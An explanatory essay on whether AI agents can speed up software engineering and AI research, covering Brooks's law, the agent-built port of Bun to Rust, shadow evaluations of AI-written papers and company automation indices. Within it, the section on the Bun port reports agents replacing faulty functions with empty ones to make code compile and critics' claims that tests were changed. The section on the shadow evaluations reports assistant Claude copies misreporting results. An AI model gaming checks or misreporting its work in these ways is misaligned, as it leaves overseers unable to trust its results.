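Brooks estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He added programmers when the project fell behind schedule, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), is that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

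One reason is that newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy. Another is that communication can take more of each person's time as the team grows. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. If every pair spent an hour a week keeping each other informed, each member of the small team would spend four hours a week on this, and each member of the large team would spend 49, which is more than a working week. Real teams avoid this by splitting into groups that agree how their parts will connect. But someone has to design the split, and mistakes in it often appear only when the groups put their parts together.

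Brooks also proposed a scheduling rule that sets aside a third of a project for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing the parts and a quarter for testing the whole. From these fractions, Amdahl's law gives how much faster the whole project would go if one or more stages were instant.

| Work that becomes instant | Share of the schedule | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1/6 | 1.2 times |
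| Coding and testing the parts | 5/12 | 1.7 times |
| Coding and all testing | 2/3 | 3 times |
| Coding, all testing and half the planning | 5/6 | 6 times |

The first row resembles Demirer and colleagues' finding that far more code led to only a few more releases. The later rows matter more for the future, because agents already run tests and fix what fails.

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty lies in the problem itself, in working out exactly what a program should do and designing parts that fit together. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. If a fraction *f* of the effort goes to accidental difficulty, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *f*). A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental difficulty takes up at least nine-tenths of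 the effort, and Brooks doubted that it did. He predicted that no single advance would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

That argument assumes that tools take over accidental work and leave the essential work to people. An AI system that could find out what users need and design a program to meet those needs would be doing essential work, so Brooks's ceiling would not apply to it.

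An opinion article in Fortune (2026) claims that AI has already made Brooks's law obsolete, because AI companies can spend their capital on computing power instead of staff. It cites internal data in which the larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies. Revenue per employee also depends on prices, demand and spending on chips, so it is weak evidence about how well large teams work together.

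### How often large projects fail

The most quoted failure rates for software projects come from the Standish Group, a consultancy. In its 1994 CHAOS report, Standish classed only 16 percent of projects as successful and 31 percent as cancelled. The rest were late, over budget or missing features. Standish put the average cost overrun at 189 percent.

Researchers have disputed these numbers. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold (2006) found that other surveys of the period gave an average overrun of about 33 percent, and that Standish seemed to have asked managers for stories of failure. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef (2010) objected to the definition of success, which required a project to match its original estimates. A company could therefore raise its success rate by padding its estimates.

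Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects of all kinds, has collected better data. He and Alexander Budzier (2011) examined 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent, but one project in six overran by 200 percent on average. In a later dataset, from Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), the average overrun is 73 percent. The worst 18 percent of projects overran by an average of 447 percent, which implies that the rest averaged about 9 percent under budget.

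Most projects roughly keep to their budgets, but a minority go disastrously wrong. An overrun reflects bad forecasting as well as bad engineering, but a forecasting error alone is unlikely to explain a project that costs five times its budget. This matters because a self-improvement loop would need one large project after another. If each generation of AI depended on one new system, and agents had the same 18 percent risk of disaster as people, the chance of at least one disaster in five generations would be 63 percent. A disaster would delay the loop but not necessarily end it.

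### The Virtual Case File

The FBI's Virtual Case File shows how such a disaster happens. In 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to give its agents modern access to their old case records. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI expanded the job to replacing the whole case system. Harry Goldstein tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (2005).

The requirements ran to more than 800 pages, and FBI staff requested about 400 changes after work had begun. To save time, SAIC split its programmers into eight teams that worked in parallel, and then had great trouble combining their work. SAIC delivered the system in December 2003, but the FBI refused to accept it. An arbitrator examined 59 disputed problems and attributed 19 to the FBI's changing demands and 40 to SAIC's mistakes. In 2005 the FBI abandoned the system, which had about 700,000 lines of code and cost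 around $170 million.

SAIC's programmers produced plenty of code, but they lacked stable requirements from the FBI and a design that let eight teams' work fit together. Writing code faster would not have helped with either problem. The successor system, Sentinel, also ran late under an outside contractor until the FBI took over in 2010. The bureau planned to cut contract staff from about 220 to 40, and the system went into use in 2012.

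Much faster programming could still have changed the outcome. If the FBI could have had a complete new version every few weeks, its agents could have tried each one, complained about it and asked for another. They would have discovered their requirements by using the system rather than by writing 800 pages in advance. Until recently no one could rebuild a program of that size so quickly.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

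Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and also packages and tests it. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to port (translate) all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner has an interest in the port's success, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, but the code and its history are public.

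In Zig, programmers must release each piece of memory themselves once the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program's memory use keeps growing. If they release it too early or twice, the program can crash. Both kinds of bug had affected Bun for years. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

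Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that a port by hand would have occupied three engineers who knew the code for about a year, with no time for any other improvement. He says the team would never have done it. With agents, the port went through five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other agents, and a further group of agents listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
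2. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.
3. About 64 agents then translated the whole program, at a peak rate of 1,300 lines a minute. None of the result worked yet.
4. The agents corrected about 16,000 errors that the compiler had found.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the failures. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

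The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that code which compiled without errors would free the same memory twice.

Sumner did not write the Rust code himself, but he had to correct how the agents worked. Two minutes into the full translation, the agents began undoing one another's work, because they shared one copy of the files and used commands that affected all of it. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He changed the instructions, and they stopped doing this within hours.

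Sixty-four agents can form 2,016 pairs, but these agents had little need to communicate because each could work on its own files, using the old code and a shared guide. Brooks's law applies least when a job can be split into such independent parts.

On May 14, eleven days after the start, the new version passed every test on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports, and Sumner merged it. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The computing would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

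### From the merge to a release

The port passed every test, but Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning new faults in features that used to work. He reports that the team has fixed them all. In one, the Zig code updated a list inside a check that ran in every version of the program. The line looked almost identical in Rust, but Rust removes that kind of check from finished programs, so the finished program no longer updated the list.

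The port also brought the intended benefits. It fixed 128 bugs that remained in the last Zig release. When Sumner had Bun package the same project 2,000 times in a row, peak memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes in the old version to 0.6 in the new one. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy on his computer.

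Critics dispute how finished the port was. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that the $165,000 figure leaves out the work after the merge and apparently the cost of running the tests. Between July 9 and July 27, the number of open pull requests from Bun's automated agent rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reports that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all sources by mid-August, and lists release dates that Sumner announced and then missed. The pull request counts are better evidence of a review backlog than of a broken program.

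A more serious charge from critics, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, is that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that the port skipped or deleted no tests, but that does not rule out changes to them. Some changes would have been legitimate. For example, one test expected an error when Bun read very deeply nested data, and the port failed it because it could read the data without an error.

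*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on August 20, 98 days after the merge. The port itself was about 33 times as fast as Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand. If a port by hand would also have needed 98 days between merge and release, the whole job was only about four times as fast. The true figure is probably higher, because the team spent part of those 98 days on new features.

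Agents now do most of the maintenance too. In one summer month, Bun's automated agent made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790, by Piirainen's count. The work has not slowed down, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues on October 10.

### Why a port is easier than a new design

The difficulty of porting a program is mostly accidental in Brooks's sense. The Zig version already defined what Bun should do in almost every situation, so the agents never had to decide what to build. They also had a working original of every file to copy. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, repeating the feat requires a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily on computing.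 The FBI could not have written such tests because its requirements kept changing.

Sumner also made the job easier by keeping the old design and leaving improvements for later. About 4 percent of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks on memory. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), says that Bun's code had horrified his team for years. He is not impartial, since Bun abandoned his language, but if he is right, a faithful port preserved much of what was wrong with the code. Even Bun's largest addition since then, a program that checks TypeScript code for errors, is a port of an existing checker, and the team measured it against TypeScript's own tests.

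Agents have also written large programs from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux operating system, for just under 20,000 dollars. The problem was already familiar. Published standards define the C language, good tests existed, and Carlini used an established compiler to locate the files that the new one compiled incorrectly. Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. The company Cursor reported a similar experiment in January 2026, in which agents wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week.

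Neither project provides much evidence about maintenance. Lockwood noted in July that both had gone for months without a commit. Brooks estimated that a program takes three times as much effort if other people are to use and maintain it, and three times as much again if it must work as part of a larger system. By that estimate, a demonstration takes about a ninth of the work of a finished product. Both experiments used models from around the start of 2026, so their failures may be out of date, but newer models alone don't provide the missing evidence. That would require a large system that agents had designed to meet uncertain requirements and then maintained for years, and Bun's record in Rust is only five months long.

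### Whether AI development is a large software project

The core of a language model is a small program. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a project for teaching and experiments, defines a model in about 300 lines of code and trains it in about 300 more, which is enough to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2. A leading model needs much more code around it, but its abilities are in its weights, which are learned in training rather than written by programmers. OpenAI gave GPT-3 more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and kept nearly the same design. The new model was far more capable, though its code was not a hundred times as complicated.

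This greatly weakens the engineer's objection. When a model suggests a change to the training method, developers can train two small models, one with the change and one without, to see which does better. That also answers Bach's question about doing a terrible job, because even if most of the suggestions are terrible, developers can discard them, though the tests use computing power. Bach partly expected something like this, since he thought an interesting AI would have to grow out of networks of neuron-like parts, in a "delicate and buggy process".

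But the software around the training does fit the objection. Google engineers led by David Sculley estimated in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that a mature system might contain at most 5 percent machine learning code. Much of the rest connects components. They also found that these systems are hard to divide into independent parts, because a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. Sumner's method of giving each agent its own files would work less well there.

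Infrastructure is the most conventional part. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, as Bach would predict of a complicated system. Yet Meta's software restarted the training automatically in nearly every case, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times. The chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, so good engineering had made frequent breakdowns tolerable, at least for this system. Agents can help with this kind of work because crashes are easy to detect.

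Faults that cause no crash are harder to diagnose. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16 percent of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Anthropic's tests did not reveal the problem clearly, and engineers took weeks to separate the causes.

Errors in training data can last even longer. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark questions from the training text for GPT-3, but a bug left some in. By the time the researchers noticed, retraining the model would have cost too much. A programmer can correct a line of an ordinary program and run it again within minutes, but correcting a mistake in training data may have to wait for the next generation of the model.

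Evaluating models is more like the Virtual Case File than Bun, because developers have no older program to supply the right answers. They have to decide what a better model would do, turn that into tasks and scores, and revise both as models improve. Even SWE-bench Verified included dozens of problems with faulty tests. Bun's agents got their code to compile by emptying functions, and Sumner caught this because he was reading their work and had a million other checks to run. If a model were trained with a scoring program that accepted empty functions, it would learn to write more of them, and its scores would rise while its programming got worse.

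## Can AI do AI research?

Writing code is only one part of building a better model. A research project has roughly five steps: choosing a question, designing experiments, writing the code, running it, and judging the results.

A researcher might suspect that a language model learns more if its training text goes from easy to hard. To test this, she has to define "easy", plan a fair comparison with text in random order, write the training code and find enough chips to run it. If the ordered text does no better, she must decide whether the idea is wrong or her test was too small to detect a benefit. A bad decision can waste months, even if the code was good.

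AI agents now do much of the work of coding and running experiments without help. Their success at the other steps of research depends mostly on whether a program can score the work.

### Writing and running experiments

One benchmark tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later.

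Anthropic has also given successive versions of Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asked them to make it run faster. In May 2025 Claude made it about 3 times as fast as the original, and in April 2026 about 52 times as fast. Such a large gain is possible only when the original program is very inefficient. Developers have already tuned the software for their largest training runs, which leaves much less room for improvement. The results are good evidence that Claude has become better at optimising code, but they don't mean that Anthropic can train its leading models 52 times as fast.

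Agents at OpenAI do some kinds of engineering much better than others. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working on their own succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching the runs, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that serves finished models to users.

### Research with an automatic score

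When a program can score the result, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help. This can work even if most of the changes fail, as long as the score measures the right thing.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys such experiments, including one that Anthropic published in April 2026. In that experiment, several AI agents worked in parallel on better ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. This problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weaker model stands in for the people. A program scored each training method by how well the stronger model performed. The agents outperformed two human researchers who had worked on the same problem, but the human effort was limited, and people had chosen both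 the question and the scoring method before the agents started.

The company Prime Intellect has tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In May 2026 it reported that agents had beaten its human baseline. A larger experiment followed in August, with 153 runs across 18 models. According to Build Fast with AI's newsletter *AI News Today August 24 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the performance gap the experiment measured, while Claude Opus 5 closed 52 to 54 percent. Prime Intellect ran each model several times, which makes it less likely that a weak model ranked highly because of one lucky run.

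Some systems improve parts of themselves in this way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents edit their own code, and the system keeps versions based on their scores on SWE-bench and another programming test. A system from the company Weco rewrites the tools and instructions that guide its own experiments. Weco called it the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. Both systems change the software around a model but not its weights, so they are examples of the short loops whose gains Ord expects to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

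### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics is the other field where a program can check difficult work. In Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, a small program verifies that each step follows from the ones before it. A reader who trusts that program only needs to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and that the proof adds no assumptions.

AI companies announced many results in autumn 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model of that name, claims two results on the gaps between prime numbers. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had credited the same model in September with a result on the equations of fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz mentioned a claim that Claude had helped produce a Lean proof of the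 Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had not yet assessed the claim.

Mathematicians can check a complete Lean proof of a known conjecture fairly quickly, but checking hundreds of ordinary manuscripts could take specialists years. Until specialists have checked them, the manuscripts without Lean proofs are best treated as unverified claims.

Even if all the mathematical results hold up, AI research would be harder than mathematics in one respect. A mathematician can state a conjecture exactly, and a correct proof settles it. AI researchers often have to decide what would count as an answer, and an experiment that worked on a small model may fail on a large one.

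### What peer review can show

Several teams have tested AI on research that has no automatic score by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. The AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, produced three manuscripts for a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

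In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to produce a paper using a chain of six AI agents, each responsible for one stage of the research. Three attempts failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. Recurring problems included agents falling back on methods familiar from their training data, drifting from the plan when it became difficult to carry out, and losing track of earlier work.

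Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

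### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test, which they call shadow evaluation, that avoids some of these problems. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and its authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In the first, a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether developers can divide a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. In the second, a team that included Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto studied models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when such a model became less accurate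 on new data, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running different companies' models as agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for graphics processors, its own computer and full web access. It could delegate work to other copies of Claude and get reviews of its drafts from a copy that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI review services.

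After five days, both agents had submitted papers that their own AI reviewer rated "weak reject", and they had listed what they would do with more time. The team then gave them a sixth day. It also repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked for a clearer rewrite, because the writing was almost impossible to follow. Otherwise the agents worked alone.

The original authors gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
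|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote scripts that reproduced every result. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

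The original authors also praised the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Researchers already knew that training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it behave badly much more widely. An agent found that this did not happen when it trained a model only on the style of such answers, a minor result that interested the original authors.

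Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make their findings look better. Assistant copies of Claude misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case.

### Why both papers failed

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The agent studying personality traits had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Days later it ran a fair comparison with a rival method, and the result overturned the main claim of its paper.

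The agent working on the detector considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. Its tests relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. It then argued that information from inside the model could not help detect the problem. Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts cannot show that every other approach would fail.

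Neither agent made good use of criticism. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. A human researcher might have started again, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats until the papers consisted of careful negative findings that answered very little. They could have given the question to a fresh copy of Claude without the history of failed attempts, but rarely did.

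They also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its reviewer. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

These failures were mainly in designing experiments and judging results. The agents began with sensible ideas and had enough skill to test them, but when an experiment gave poor results, they could not tell whether the idea was bad or the test was.

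They may be able to learn this. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their judgements as scores in reinforcement learning, much as they use program tests to teach coding. The experiment can't show whether the reviewers are that good, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside services also recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

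### How much two rejections can tell us

Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would still fail both times in a quarter of such experiments. The low scores make bad luck a less likely explanation, but both questions came from one kind of research. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects most of the papers that people submit.

The graders were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's detailed logs, so that others could check their interpretation. Their collaborators' median forecast was a 30 percent chance that a paper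 would earn at least a weak accept, so the result was not a great surprise.

They repeated the detector experiment with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's agent program, Codex. The model spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It used a real data set in which conditions had changed, an improvement on Claude's artificial ones, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. Similar failures in Codex make it less likely that OpenClaw caused the original ones.

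The team plans further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so a failure by the public version might be weak evidence of what the models available to Anthropic's staff can do. Until someone tests the newest models in this way, the rejections show only what the models of mid-2026 could do with a general-purpose agent program.

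Some evidence suggests that AI judgement is improving on smaller decisions. A gentic.news summary of Anthropic's June report describes a comparison of the next steps that Claude and human researchers chose during research sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project that a person has set up is easier than realising that the project needs a new direction. The report still describes choosing important problems and recognising dead ends as human strengths.

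How much this weakness matters for self-improvement depends on where better models come from. If most progress comes from raising scores researchers have already chosen, agents could speed it up a great deal with their current judgement. If it depends on occasional new ideas and on knowing which experiments to abandon, people will still limit its pace. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

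### Anthropic's automation index

Some AI companies have begun to publish figures, drawn from their own records, on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research and development Claude does and how independently. Anthropic said Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

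The index is more useful than a count of merged code because it covers the whole research process. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a Claude model might share Claude's blind spots about how much a person contributed. The index also counts work that crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement could have produced a sharp rise if Claude had been just short of leading many tasks in February.

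The share also doesn't measure the increase in speed. By Amdahl's law, even if the 26 percent of the work that Claude led at the time had taken no time at all, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision would reduce that gain. But Claude may also speed up work that people still lead, which the 26 percent leaves out.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

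The company's later figures show how far an intern of this kind is from working reliably. They give the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed successfully:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Agents therefore failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person about a working day. OpenAI's claim about tasks that take a few days can be true only if it means the system completes some of them, not that it usually does.

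If the tasks in each row cluster around the middle of the range, METR's curve gives OpenAI's agents a rough 50 percent time horizon of a little over two hours in October, up from about 50 minutes in March. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours on METR's tests in the spring. Different models did the two sets of tasks, and OpenAI's estimates of human working time may be based on staff who know its systems well, whereas METR's professionals were new to each task. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that research inside a company is much harder for agents than tests with complete instructions.

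OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its staff did as much as the full team without agents, each person would be about 1.7 times as productive. This is another estimate by people judging their own work, but choosing between agents and colleagues may make them consider the agents' value more carefully. The median researcher's use of agents would cost an outside customer $2,400 a day.

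OpenAI has made larger claims with less evidence. In July it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page safety report on those models does not mention this.

### What OpenAI means by "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards, and self-improvement is one of the abilities it tracks. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. A model would show this by being a superhuman research scientist, or by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took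 in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

High therefore describes a very good assistant, and only Critical comes close to an intelligence explosion. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed no model in that family at High. On November 17, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, making it the first publicly released OpenAI model with that rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, did not reach High.

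Mowshowitz lists the five tests behind the assessment:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
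| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing model at a given task, with limited time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and make accurate predictions for new examples |

The debugging test comes closest to requiring the model to judge results, because it has to explain a failure that puzzled or delayed real researchers, but each answer concerns a single experiment that someone else designed. In the other four tests, the model tries to improve a measure that OpenAI chose. Astra could do extremely well on all five and still abandon a promising idea after five hours, as the agents did in the shadow evaluation.

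Mowshowitz was struck by the jump in the NanoGPT score, which he took as a sign of how quickly AI can go from "not that helpful" to "very helpful" on a task. He also wanted OpenAI to explain why some scores had fallen. He considers the tests too few to give a full picture but adequate when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. That experience is relevant because the definition of High concerns how much a model helps researchers, but outsiders have little way to check OpenAI's experience.

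## Has AI progress sped up because of AI?

If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. A more direct test than counting code or finished tasks is to score each new model's capabilities, check whether the scores are rising faster, and then work out why. Counts of code and finished tasks can't show whether models are improving faster, because they measure the work done rather than the models it produces.

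### How an index measures pace

A single benchmark can't track progress over many years. GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate the leading models of 2026, and every new model now gets nearly full marks on most tests from GPT-4's time. A capabilities index solves this problem by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale.

Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

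score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a sets how steeply scores rise as models pass that level of difficulty. If a is 0.1, a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the test's difficulty, 73 percent when its capability is ten points higher, and 88 percent when it is twenty points higher. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the available results. GPT-4 and the newest models can be compared even if they took different tests, because models from the years between them took some of the tests from each group.

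Epoch AI chose the scale's zero point and the size of a point arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10 percent more capable than GPT-5. Neither choice affects comparisons of how fast scores rise. If the best score rises by 8 points one year and 16 the next, it rises twice as fast in the second year whatever the units.

The comparison assumes that a one-point gain represents as much progress near the top of the scale as it does lower down, which is hard to verify. The newest models' scores are also the least certain, because few benchmarks are still difficult enough to tell these models apart.

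### The speed-up of 2024

On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. *METR Time Horizons* uses the same change to check its own finding that time horizons began to lengthen about twice as fast.

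AI assistance is very unlikely to have caused that speed-up. Claude Code was not released until February 2025, and the programmers in METR's first trial were slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, which developers began to use on a larger scale to train models such as o1 to reason at length before answering. The pace of progress therefore nearly doubled once without much help from AI, so attributing a later doubling to AI would require ruling out another change of this kind.

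Public scores have since risen fairly steadily. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, a rate of about 16 points a year, which is barely above the earlier trend. The best public models across all companies therefore show little sign of a second doubling.

Anthropic's results looked different. Its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored much higher than its predecessor. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the jump to estimate a 50 percent time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 hours two months earlier. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, so the projection remains untested.

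In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gave less dramatic explanations for the jump. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic might also have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. If so, the company had brought forward some of its future progress and could not keep repeating the increase. Later models and internal records could settle the question, but a single model could not.

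### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to those records. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned staff equal to about two and a half full-time people to the work from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

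Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

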